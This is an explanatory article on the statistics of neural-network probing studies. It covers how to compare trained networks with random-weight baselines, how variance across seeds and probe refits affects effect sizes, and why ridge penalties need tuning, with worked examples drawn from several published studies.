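# Comparing trained and untrained networks in probing studies: seed variance, statistical power and effects in standard-deviation units

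## Probes, seeds and why chance is not enough as a baseline

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. At each layer, the activations form a vector. If a probe can predict from that vector whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, the vector carries information about tense. Researchers use probes to study what language models and, more recently, models of molecules and cells represent internally.

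Untrained networks often give good probe scores too. Researchers therefore run the same probe on networks of the same architecture with random weights, and report how much higher the trained networks score, often in standard deviations. Training a network takes much more compute than drawing random weights, so these comparisons tend to include only a handful of trained networks but as many untrained ones as the researcher wants.

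### Training and scoring a probe

In _What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector_, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. For the tense task, they took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of books and used a parser to label the main verb of each as past or present. They ran the sentences through an encoder and trained a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, keeping the encoder's weights frozen. They tested the classifier on 10,000 new sentences. None of the main-verb forms in the test sentences appeared in the training sentences, so the classifier could not succeed by learning a list of verbs.

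The quantity to predict, here tense, is the target. The probe's performance on the held-out sentences is the probe score, and most papers give it as accuracy, AUC or R². Accuracy is the share of test items the probe gets right. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) suits yes-or-no targets: it is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a numerical target the usual score is

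R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true value for test item i, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean of the true values. The top of the fraction is the probe's squared error and the bottom is the total variation of the target. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that does worse than the mean goes negative.

The denominator of that fraction depends only on the dataset. A probe with a mean squared error of 1 has an R² of 0.75 if the target's variance is 4, but 0.2 if the variance is 1.25. A raw R² therefore can't be interpreted on its own, which is why *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor computed from the input.

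### What a seed fixes

A seed is the integer that starts the random number generator used to draw a network's initial weights and shuffle its training examples. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and assembled ten seeds for each size. Within a size, the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches changed, while the code, data and training settings stayed the same. The networks had similar overall accuracy and similar probe scores on seven linguistic tasks, but they often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

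Two runs of the same training recipe drift apart because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one, so a tiny difference at the start can grow. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated an earlier finding that flipping a single bit in the starting weights makes two runs disagree as much as runs with unrelated seeds do, though the result depended on how long training lasted.

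It also matters little whether the experimenter varies the initial weights, the data order or both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models per condition and reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models still varied substantially with the data order fixed.

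Good starting weights do not explain why some seeds do better than others. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) crossed the initial weights of ten seeds with the data orders of the same ten and fully pre-trained a model for every combination. A seed's original score was almost uncorrelated with how well its weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other weights (0.02). The study ran each combination only once, so the evidence that initial weights and data order interact is only suggestive.

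Here, a trained seed is one network trained from its own random start, and a random initialisation is an untrained network of the same architecture with freshly drawn random weights. A probe score from one trained seed is a single draw from the scores that the training recipe could have produced.

### Good scores without training

Conneau and colleagues also probed encoders with random weights. The table gives accuracies for one of their architectures, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. The "averaged word vectors" baseline has no encoder and uses only the mean of the word vectors that every encoder received as input.

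| Target | Majority guess | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Has a word been swapped? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs? | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

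Measured against chance, the translation encoder looks as if it had learned a great deal about tense. Measured against the untrained encoder, its lead is 0.3 points. The information was in the input all along: word vectors record whether a verb form is past or present, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense of the whole sentence. (These word vectors had themselves come from training on text, so "untrained" applies only to the layers above them.)

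Random layers pass such information on because multiplying a vector by a random matrix scrambles it but destroys little of it. A random layer can even make a target easier to read, since projecting inputs nonlinearly into a space with more dimensions tends to make classes easier to separate with a simple boundary (Cover's theorem, 1965). A similar effect may explain why the untrained encoder scored 73.3 on the swapped-word task, against 54.2 for averaged word vectors. Conneau and colleagues attributed this result to biases in the architecture but could not say which ones. In the last row, training lowered the score because the translation encoder had discarded word identities that the random one kept.

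Today's language models show the same effect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in individual activation dimensions, done without training a probe. Three models with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68 AUC, and their trained counterparts scored between 0.76 and 0.84. Since chance is 0.5, roughly a third to a half of the trained models' margin above chance was present before training. The paper attributes the untrained models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection.

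A probe can also score well without a good representation by learning the task itself. A large classifier with plenty of labelled examples can memorise which words go with which labels if the vectors differ enough to tell the words apart, and vectors from a randomly weighted network usually do.

### Early answers, 2018 to 2020

Early studies probed older recurrent networks, but their controls are still in use. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed for parts of speech and for a much finer set of grammatical categories. Their untrained networks came within 3 points of the best trained network on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer categories. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the first layer of the untrained network fell from 93.7% to 74.5% on parts of speech, while the same layer of their largest language model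 fell only from 96.7% to 94.8%. Giving each word its most frequent tag would have scored 81.8%.

Zhang and Bowman suspected memorisation and tested for it by training probes to name a neighbouring word. Probes on untrained networks did this better than probes on any trained one. Limiting the probe's data therefore controls for much of the memorising, but the size of the trained network's advantage then depends on how much data the researcher allows. The study also lists only two random initialisations, which is too few to estimate how much untrained networks differ from one another.

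Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, reported means and standard deviations over five seeds for each kind of random encoder. Averaged over ten language tasks, the best random encoder trailed the trained encoder InferSent by 1.7 points and beat another trained encoder, SkipThought, by 0.4. SkipThought had taken about a month to train, but it used older word vectors, which put it at a slight disadvantage. They also insisted that a random baseline should have as many dimensions as the trained encoder, since a longer vector gives the classifier more parameters to fit. The study reports only a single score per task for InferSent and SkipThought, so it doesn't show how much the trained encoders' results vary across seeds.

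Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network and replaced the labels. In their control task, every distinct word gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. No network could have learned these tags from language, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was only 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, at 97.3%, but it could memorise far more and scored 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5.

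Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task simply memorises, and that a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English, has only one tag in the control. The task may therefore be too unlike language to be a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study by the selectivity measure, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite.

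Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed the score itself. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both hold the network's vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block without any model, trains a probe on it, uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, retrains on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

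L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next. If the vectors make the target easy to read, the probe predicts well after few examples and the code is short. On parts of speech, the first layer of ELMo and a version with random weights above the word vectors were close in accuracy, 97.8% and 95.7%. Their code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

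Description length accounts for the effort a probe needs without requiring a hand-picked data limit or probe size. It was also more stable. In a separate test with the real tags, changing only the probe's seed reversed the accuracy ranking of two ELMo layers but did not change their ranking by code length. Even with this measure, a difference of 102 kilobits between one trained and one randomised network is hard to interpret without knowing how much two randomised networks would differ.

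### Random labels and random weights test different things

The random-label control is still the more familiar of the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to language models' reasoning by shuffling labels among states at the same position in the chain of thought, and all 50 of the paper's main probes outperformed that control. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe predicted the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 87.98% accuracy, while an identical probe trained on random labels did no better than chance.

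A result like that rules out a probe that is merely memorising, but it doesn't show whether training put the information there. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that builds drug-like molecules step by step. With random labels, their probes scored between 0.49 and 0.52 AUC, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. With real targets, R² was 0.586 for drug-likeness and 0.996 for molecular size. They then repeated the procedure on the same architecture with random weights. Drug-likeness came out at 0.581, and training added no more than 0.036 on any of the eleven targets. The probes were reading chemistry that the molecular graph supplies to any network of that design, trained or not.

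### Decodable and used

A quantity is decodable if a probe can predict it from the network's activations, and it is used if the network's later computation depends on it. The untrained network shows that decodability does not imply use. A probe can predict drug-likeness from it almost as well as from the trained network, even though the untrained network has learned no task for which it could use drug-likeness.

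Similar probe scores on trained and untrained networks also do not show that training changed nothing. The trained network in that study generates high-scoring molecules that can be synthesised, and the untrained one cannot, so A S and colleagues conclude that their probes are insensitive to what training changed. Even a large lead over untrained networks would show only that training made a quantity easier to read, which can happen as a by-product of learning something else. To show that the network uses the quantity, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the output changes. Reports that skip this step are common enough that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists presenting decodability as computation among the field's failure modes.

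The comparison with untrained networks has a narrower purpose: to determine whether the trained score falls outside the range of scores from untrained networks, by how much, and whether this target could have shown a difference at all.

The molecule study shows why the number of random initialisations matters. It used one, so the ±0.016 it reports for the untrained drug-likeness score reflects variation between splits of the probing data, not between networks. A S and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that more initialisations will not make a gap of 0.005 significant, which seems right. The gap of 0.036 on molecular flexibility is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much that score varies between random networks.

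Tense may leave little room for training to improve a sentence encoder's score. Averaged word vectors already reached 89.1%, and none of the seven training tasks that Conneau and colleagues tried took the bidirectional encoder above 90.9%. On parse-tree depth, accuracy rose from 46.2% without training to 63.8% with the most favourable training task, which taught the encoder to output parse trees. A tie between trained and untrained encoders would therefore be much more informative on tree depth than on tense.

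## Building the distribution of untrained networks

An untrained distribution is the set of probe scores from applying one probing recipe to many networks of the same architecture, each with freshly drawn random weights. Researchers usually measure a trained network's lead over these networks in units of the distribution's standard deviation, called the untrained spread. Building the distribution involves several choices, and at least one of them can change the scores as much as training does.

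### The procedure

A comparison with k trained seeds goes as follows:

1. Fix the architecture, the layer to read, and the rule that turns the layer's activations into one vector per input, such as an average over the words of a sentence.
2. Fix the probing dataset and its split into training and test items, so that every network receives the same inputs. (Agents that act in an environment complicate this step, because trained and untrained agents visit different states.)
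3. Fix the probe recipe: the type of probe, any rescaling of the activations, and the procedure for choosing the probe's settings.
4. Draw B sets of weights with the initialisation code that the trained seeds used, changing only the seed.
5. Run the dataset through each untrained network and save the activations.
6. Fit a new probe to each network's activations and score it on the test items.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for the trained seeds.

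Each network needs its own probe because the twelfth activation in one random network has nothing to do with the twelfth in another. If u₁, …, u_B are the untrained scores, with mean ū, and t̄ is the mean score of the trained seeds, then

untrained spread = √[ Σ (u_b − ū)² / (B − 1) ]

gap = t̄ − ū

Steps 2 and 3 keep other sources of noise out of the spread. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which analyses language models during pre-training, used a single seed in each of three repeat runs to set both the train/test split and the probe's starting weights, so the variation between runs combines the two. That suited the study's aim of measuring how much probe accuracy varied overall. In an untrained distribution, the same practice would inflate the spread with noise unrelated to the networks. Using one split for every network avoids this. Averaging each network's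 score over the same few splits is better still, because the result then depends less on one lucky split.

Running many untrained networks takes little compute. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran the image model DINOv3-B/16 at about 1,100 images per second on one GPU. At that speed, running 20,000 images through each of 100 untrained copies would take about half an hour in total. The study used five untrained copies of this model and, on its main dataset, one untrained copy of each other model.

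For some architectures, it isn't obvious what "untrained" should mean. Batch normalisation layers, common in older image networks, rescale activations using averages collected during training, and a new network has only placeholder values. Replacing these with averages from the probing images would let the untrained network adapt to data. Kutluozen and colleagues kept the placeholders for ResNet-50, the one such network they tested, and excluded it from their counts. Keeping the placeholders and replacing them are both defensible if the researcher reports the choice and applies it to all B networks.

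### What to randomise

Instead of redrawing every weight, some researchers keep part of the trained network, and others scramble its weights or stop training early, so their comparisons test different things.

| Version | What it keeps from training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights freshly drawn | Nothing | How readable is the target before training? |
| Random weights with each trained matrix's mean and variance | The scale of the weights | Would weights of the right size be enough? |
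| Random weights except in the embeddings | The word vectors | Do the layers above the word vectors help? |
| One random block in a trained network | All other blocks | Does the readout depend on this block? |
| Shuffled trained weights | Every value, but not its position | Does the arrangement of the weights matter? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Early learning | When does the target become easier to read? |

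Freshly drawn weights are the natural default because every trained network started with weights drawn from the same distribution. The Monte Carlo test for this comparison relies on the trained scores being distributed like the untrained ones if training has no effect on the probe score.

The other versions have limits. If the word vectors stay trained, as they did in Conneau and colleagues' study, the comparison leaves out the effect of training on those vectors. When a researcher randomises a single block, the trained blocks after it receive inputs unlike any they received in training. That mismatch may lower the probe score even if the original block computed nothing relevant to the target.

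Shuffling a trained network's weights preserves a few unusually large values that a Gaussian draw with the same mean and variance would probably lose. But B shuffles of one trained seed all contain that seed's values, so they don't show how other seeds would behave. Checkpoints from one training run shouldn't count as independent draws either, because they share a history. They are also partly trained, so they are unsuitable as a baseline for what training added, though they can help show when a change occurred during training.

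### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several of these versions in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026). They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations while using only a few of their many internal units, called latents, at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to a recognisable concept.

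Heap and colleagues used five Pythia language models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model and three random versions: the actual weights from before the first training step, Gaussian weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and the same Gaussian weights with the trained embeddings kept. They also ran a control in which they kept the trained model but replaced the input word vector with fresh noise each time a word appeared.

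They trained autoencoders on the activations of each version and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. The same model then used the explanation to predict whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the AUC of these predictions.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise-input control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues plot the curves but give no table of values, and they ran five seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model. The overlap in the larger models is therefore a judgement by eye, with no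 estimate of how much the random versions vary.

On the standard autoencoder metrics, the results also depended on which random weights were used. Gaussian weights matched to the trained scale gave results closer to the trained model than the true starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. If so, part of the difference between a trained network and its starting point reflects scale alone, and running both random versions would help separate the effect of scale from the other effects of training.

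The trained and random models still differed in the entropy of each latent's activation over different words, which Heap and colleagues also calculated. This entropy is low if the latent responds to a single word and high if it responds to many. It rose in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random ones, where most latents responded to one word or a handful. A latent that fires only on "trainers" is easy to explain, so the random models scored well with simple features. These scores are for explanations of latents, not for probes, but trained and random models could tie on probe scores for the same reason if the probe's target depends mostly on which words are present.

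### Tuning the probe for each network

Using the same probe on every network sounds fair, but it can put untrained networks at a large disadvantage. Many probes for numerical targets use ridge regression, which chooses weights w to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the activation vector for item i (centred on its mean), yᵢ is the target and α is a penalty that discourages large weights. Now suppose that a second network has the same activations divided by c. To make the same predictions, its probe needs weights c times as large, and the penalty term becomes c² times as large. The two networks contain identical information, but the same α penalises the second more heavily.

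The effect is easiest to see one direction at a time. Along a principal direction of the activations with variance λ, ridge regression on n training items multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight by

nλ / (nλ + α)

With n = 5,000 and α = 1, a direction with variance 0.002 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with a variance 20 times smaller keeps 33%.

Kutluozen and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment with synthetic scenes. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the twelve targets were their horizontal and depth positions. A ridge probe predicted these positions from 768 activations in DINOv3-B/16, with 5,000 scenes for training and 5,000 for testing in each of two drawing styles. The total variance of the activations was 14 to 29 times smaller in randomly initialised networks than in pretrained ones, so a penalty of 1 had the same effect as a penalty of 14 to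 29 would have had if the random networks' activations had been scaled up to the pretrained variance. The mean R² over the twelve targets was as follows:

| Ridge penalty | Pretrained | Untrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Tuned separately for each network | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

More than half of the apparent benefit of pretraining came from the penalty. Drawing more random networks would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong mean, because a fixed penalty lowers all their scores.

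The remedy is to fix the tuning procedure and let the penalty vary. For the second row of the table, Kutluozen and colleagues chose each penalty by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training half into five parts, fitted the probe on four, checked it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for checking. They searched penalties from 0.001 to 100,000. Too narrow a range would bring the same bias back, and a chosen penalty at either end suggests that the range was too narrow. The search must exclude the test items.

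Rescaling every activation to unit variance removes the overall difference in size, but the penalty still needs tuning. Random networks often vary along far fewer directions than trained ones, so the best penalty will usually differ even when the scales match. The participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², is a common measure of this spread, where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if it is spread evenly over d directions. On photographs of celebrities, the ratio was 48.2 for pretrained DINOv3-B/16 and 2.5 for its random initialisations. The study used a fixed penalty of 1 on those photographs and reports R² of 0.391 for the pretrained network and 0.069 for the random ones, so some of that gap may also be an artefact of the fixed penalty.

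In classification probes, weight decay penalises large weights in the same way, and with a fixed learning rate and number of steps, the probe learns more slowly when activations are small.

### One draw is not a distribution

When B = 1, the formula for the untrained spread divides by zero, which can have serious practical consequences. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads that let a language model continue a repeated pattern. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. To check that these heads mattered, Xu disabled them and, as a control, disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

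The intact Pythia 1B model got 4.05% of the test sequences right. Disabling one random set of heads, the set used in the main analysis, raised accuracy to 36.05%, about nine times as high. Xu then tried eight more random sets, which gave a mean accuracy of 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu found no consistent mechanism for the jump in further experiments and attributes it to variation between seeds.

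These are random choices of heads within one trained network, not random initialisations, so they do not indicate how much untrained probe scores vary. They do show how badly a single random control can mislead, and that the risk differs between models in a way one draw cannot reveal. For OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, the standard deviation over eight choices was only 0.40 points and the original draw was at the median.

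Xu recommends at least five seeds when the control's effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one adequate when the effect is small. Under that rule, a result like 36% would lead to more seeds, but a result that looked normal by luck would not. Pythia 1B's range is so wide that a result close to the intact model's 4% would not have been surprising. Untrained networks take so little compute that there is no good reason to wait for a surprising result before running more seeds.

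Researchers also cannot safely reuse the spread across seeds measured on another architecture. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares image models with brain responses, repeated its random-initialisation control over four seeds. The gap between pretrained and random networks was especially stable for the transformer ViT-B/16. The random versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet and VGG, varied more, though their averages were still below those of the pretrained models.

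### Untrained networks can score higher

Trained networks can score below untrained ones, so the comparison should test for differences in both directions. Conneau and colleagues' translation encoder had lost word identities that a random encoder kept. With tuned penalties, Kutluozen and colleagues found R² of 0.95 for an untrained ResNet-50 and 0.93 for the pretrained one on their synthetic scenes. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered objects, the untrained network scored 0.99 and the pretrained one 0.88. The batch-normalisation placeholders make this untrained control less certain, but a difference of 0.11 is large.

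In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to retrieve a stored value. The networks had two kinds of layer: a recurrent layer, which compresses the past into a fixed-size state, and an attention layer, which can look up earlier items. They measured how similarly the two kinds of layer represented inputs by the extent to which an input's nearest neighbours in one were also its nearest neighbours in the other. They had preregistered the prediction that this similarity would be higher in networks that solved the task than in random networks, but it was lower.

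| Networks | Alignment between the two kinds of layer |
|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 0.576 |
| Undertrained | 0.527 |
| Fully trained, failed the task | 0.376 |
| Fully trained, solved the task | 0.284 |

Networks that solved the task after twice as much training scored lower still, at 0.231. Chen and colleagues reported that the prediction had failed. They explain that two random layers given the same words both reflect the geometry of the input, while training gives the layers different functions. Alignment is not a probe score, but the explanation could also apply to probes, because a random network stays close to its input, and for some targets the input is already in a form convenient for a probe.

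Even for the same networks, whether the trained or the untrained one scores higher can depend on the target. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared convolutional networks with human brain scans, using five seeds per condition. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network matched the brain better than the conventionally trained one by 0.031 in correlation, while standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.006. In LOC, an area involved in recognising objects, the untrained network had the lowest score of any condition.

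A two-sided comparison is the safer default because it counts a trained score as unusual if it lies far from the untrained scores in either direction. A one-sided comparison is slightly more sensitive to improvements, but it treats a large fall the same as no change, and a large fall may be the most interesting effect of training. A researcher with a good reason to expect a rise can still use a one-sided comparison if they choose it before seeing the scores.

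### When the information was there all along

A critic might object that comparing trained and untrained networks is misconceived, because a higher probe score in the trained network can't mean that training added information about the target. A random network often preserves nearly all the information in its input, and no network can add information about a target that the input lacks.

The premise is correct, but the comparison does not depend on training adding information. A probe has a limited form and a limited number of labelled examples, so its score reflects how easily it can extract the target. The gap between trained and untrained scores measures how much easier training made this. As an illustration, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran their linear probe on raw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows R² for the pixels and for DINOv3-B/16, averaged over each dataset's targets.

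| Dataset | Raw pixels | Untrained network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic people and animals | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.496 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D (a robot arm holding objects) | 0.636 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

In the first row, positions were almost perfectly readable from the pixels. Random layers made them harder to read, and pretraining recovered much, but not all, of the loss. MPI3D was the only dataset where the targets were easier to read from the pretrained network than from the pixels. A gap over untrained networks therefore shows only that training made the targets easier to read than in an untrained network of the same design. Testing whether the trained network also improves on the raw input requires a separate comparison.

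The objection has more force for very wide networks. For a single target that is a sufficiently smooth function of the input, Kutluozen and colleagues derive a bound from older work on random features. A linear readout with mean squared error of at most ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of random features d satisfies

d ≥ K²R² / (εδ)

where K limits the size of each feature and R grows with the complexity of the target. The argument is short. Such a target equals a weighted average over all possible random features, so an average over d of them approximates it with an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of an unlucky draw. The bound guarantees only that a good readout exists, and a probe still has to find it from a finite number of examples.

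Real networks show the same tendency. On the synthetic scenes, untrained DINOv3 models with 384, 768 and 1,024 activations in the probed vector reached R² of 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74. The pretrained versions reached 0.86, 0.91 and 0.91, so the gap shrank from 0.41 to 0.17. The models also differ in depth, so width may not explain all of the change. Still, a gap measured at one size is a poor guide to the gap at another, and trained and untrained versions of a very wide network can tie because random features are enough for the probe.

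Such a tie doesn't mean that the two representations are alike. In a simulation with two targets, random networks with 1,024 features matched trained ones at an R² of 1.000. Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the probe, predicting the activations from the targets. The targets explained over 99% of the variance in networks trained with weight decay, but only about 20% in random ones. The reversed measure also has problems. On 3D Shapes, the untrained DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.67 and the trained one 0.11, because a few simple properties such as colour account for most of the variation in the pixels, and so also in the activations of a random network that stays close to its input.

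## Where the spread in probe scores comes from

The spread in probe scores across untrained networks should reflect how much random networks differ. But each score also depends on the probe's random seed and on which items were used to train and test it. Repeating one of these steps and averaging the scores reduces only the variation from that step. Before using a standard deviation as the unit for an effect, a reader needs to know what the researchers repeated to get it.

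### A simple model of the variance

| Source of variation | Scores affected | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | Trained | More trained seeds |
| Draw of random weights | Untrained | More random initialisations |
| Probe seed | Both | More probes per network |
| Split into training and test items | Both | More splits |
| Choice of items in the dataset | Both | More items |

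The probe seed sets the probe's starting weights and the order in which it receives examples. Ridge regression has a single exact solution, so a ridge probe has no seed, and refitting it on the same items gives the same result.

Suppose a researcher fits r probes to each of k trained seeds and B random initialisations, and tests them all on the same m items. If the sources are independent and their effects add up, the variance of the gap is roughly

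Var(gap) = σ_T²/k + σ_U²/B + (σ_P²/r)(1/k + 1/B) + σ_D²/m

Here σ_T is the standard deviation between trained seeds, σ_U between random initialisations, and σ_P between probes fitted to the same network. The last term, which contains σ_D, comes from the test items. If an item is equally hard for every network, it lowers both means by the same amount, so its difficulty does not affect the gap. But training may help with some items and not others, and σ_D is the standard deviation of that advantage across items. Adding networks does not reduce this term.

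The model fits accuracy better than AUC or R² because accuracy is an average over items. It leaves out the effect of the split, which behaves much like the choice of items if every network shares one split, and a smaller term for items that are hard only for particular networks.

As an illustration, let σ_T and σ_U both be 2 percentage points, σ_P 1 point and σ_D 40 points.

| Design | Standard deviation of the gap (points) |
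|---|---|
| 3 trained seeds, 100 random initialisations, 1 probe each, 2,000 test items | 1.59 |
| Same, with 1,000 random initialisations | 1.57 |
| Same as first, with 100 probes per network | 1.48 |
| Same as first, with 20,000 test items | 1.34 |
| Same as first, with 12 trained seeds | 1.13 |

A hundred probes per network reduce the standard deviation by only 7%, and four times as many trained seeds reduce it by 29%.

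Probe noise also inflates the untrained spread. With one probe per network, the standard deviation of the untrained scores estimates √(σ_U² + σ_P²), which is 2.24 points in this example instead of 2. A gap expressed in those units would be 11% too small. Averaging several probe fits per network reduces this error, but it isn't a substitute for using more networks.

### A hundred probes are not a hundred networks

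Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small GPT models on sequences of moves in the board game Othello without giving them the rules. One was trained on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They then used probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. For comparison, they probed the same architecture with random weights.

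At the seventh layer, a nonlinear probe got 26.2% of squares wrong on the random network and 1.7% on the one trained on synthetic games. The differences were much smaller with linear probes, which at the first layer had an error of 26.7% on the random network and 24.2% on the one trained on championship games.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds to check whether chance had produced these differences. Across layers, the standard deviations for the random network were 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points with linear probes and 0.03 to 0.07 with nonlinear ones. Those for the trained networks were similar, at 0.04 to 0.08 with linear probes and 0.04 to 0.10 with nonlinear ones.

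The paper does not specify whether the seeds changed the networks or only the probes, but it is much more likely that they changed only the probes. The paper refers to "a randomly initialized network" in the singular. It also gives standard deviations for both trained networks, and changing the seeds of those networks would have meant training 200 GPT models. The standard deviations are similar for trained and random networks, which also fits this reading, since probe noise could easily be about the same for both.

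If so, the reported standard deviations estimate σ_P. This is appropriate for one of the paper's conclusions, that nonlinear probes outperform linear ones on these networks, but not for judging how a trained network compares with random networks in general. The first-layer gap of 2.5 points is about 60 times the reported standard deviation of 0.04. If scores varied between random Othello networks with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same gap would be only 2.5 standard deviations. The seventh-layer gap of 24.5 points would still be large relative to almost any plausible spread between networks.

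Treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is a common mistake in experimental science, called pseudoreplication. A hundred probes with a standard deviation of 0.06 points estimate the mean score of one network to within about 0.006 points, but they give no information about the next network. For a claim about training, the unit of replication is the trained network, because a researcher would have to train another network to repeat the result.

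### Separating noise from differences between seeds

Measuring each network several times also shows how much of the apparent difference between seeds is noise. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this for agents that search for a red ball in a small grid world called XLand-MiniGrid. Some agents had an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, and others had an MLP, a simple network without memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained both types from the same 30 seeds and tested every agent on the same 64 maps. Because the agents choose actions at random from learned probabilities, the same agent can succeed on a map in one attempt and fail in the next. Each agent therefore played all the maps three more times with its weights fixed.

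The analysis used a crossed variance model:

y = μ + seed + map + (seed × map) + noise

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The seed × map term covers maps that are harder for some agents than for others. The estimates for the MLP show how the components combine into the variance between seeds when each agent plays the 64 maps once:

| Component | Variance per episode | Divide by | Contribution |
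|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 1 | 0.0032 |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 64 | 0.0021 |

Noise makes up 0.0021 of the MLP's total variance of about 0.0055, or 37%, compared with 16% for the LSTM. Playing the maps many more times would reduce the MLP's standard deviation between seeds from about 7.4 percentage points to 5.9, but no further, because the remaining variation comes from real differences between seeds.

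The same calculation works for probe scores as for these success rates, with refits in place of repeated attempts and test items in place of maps. A study can estimate σ_P and σ_U separately if it fits three probes to each network, but with one probe per network it can only measure their combined effect.

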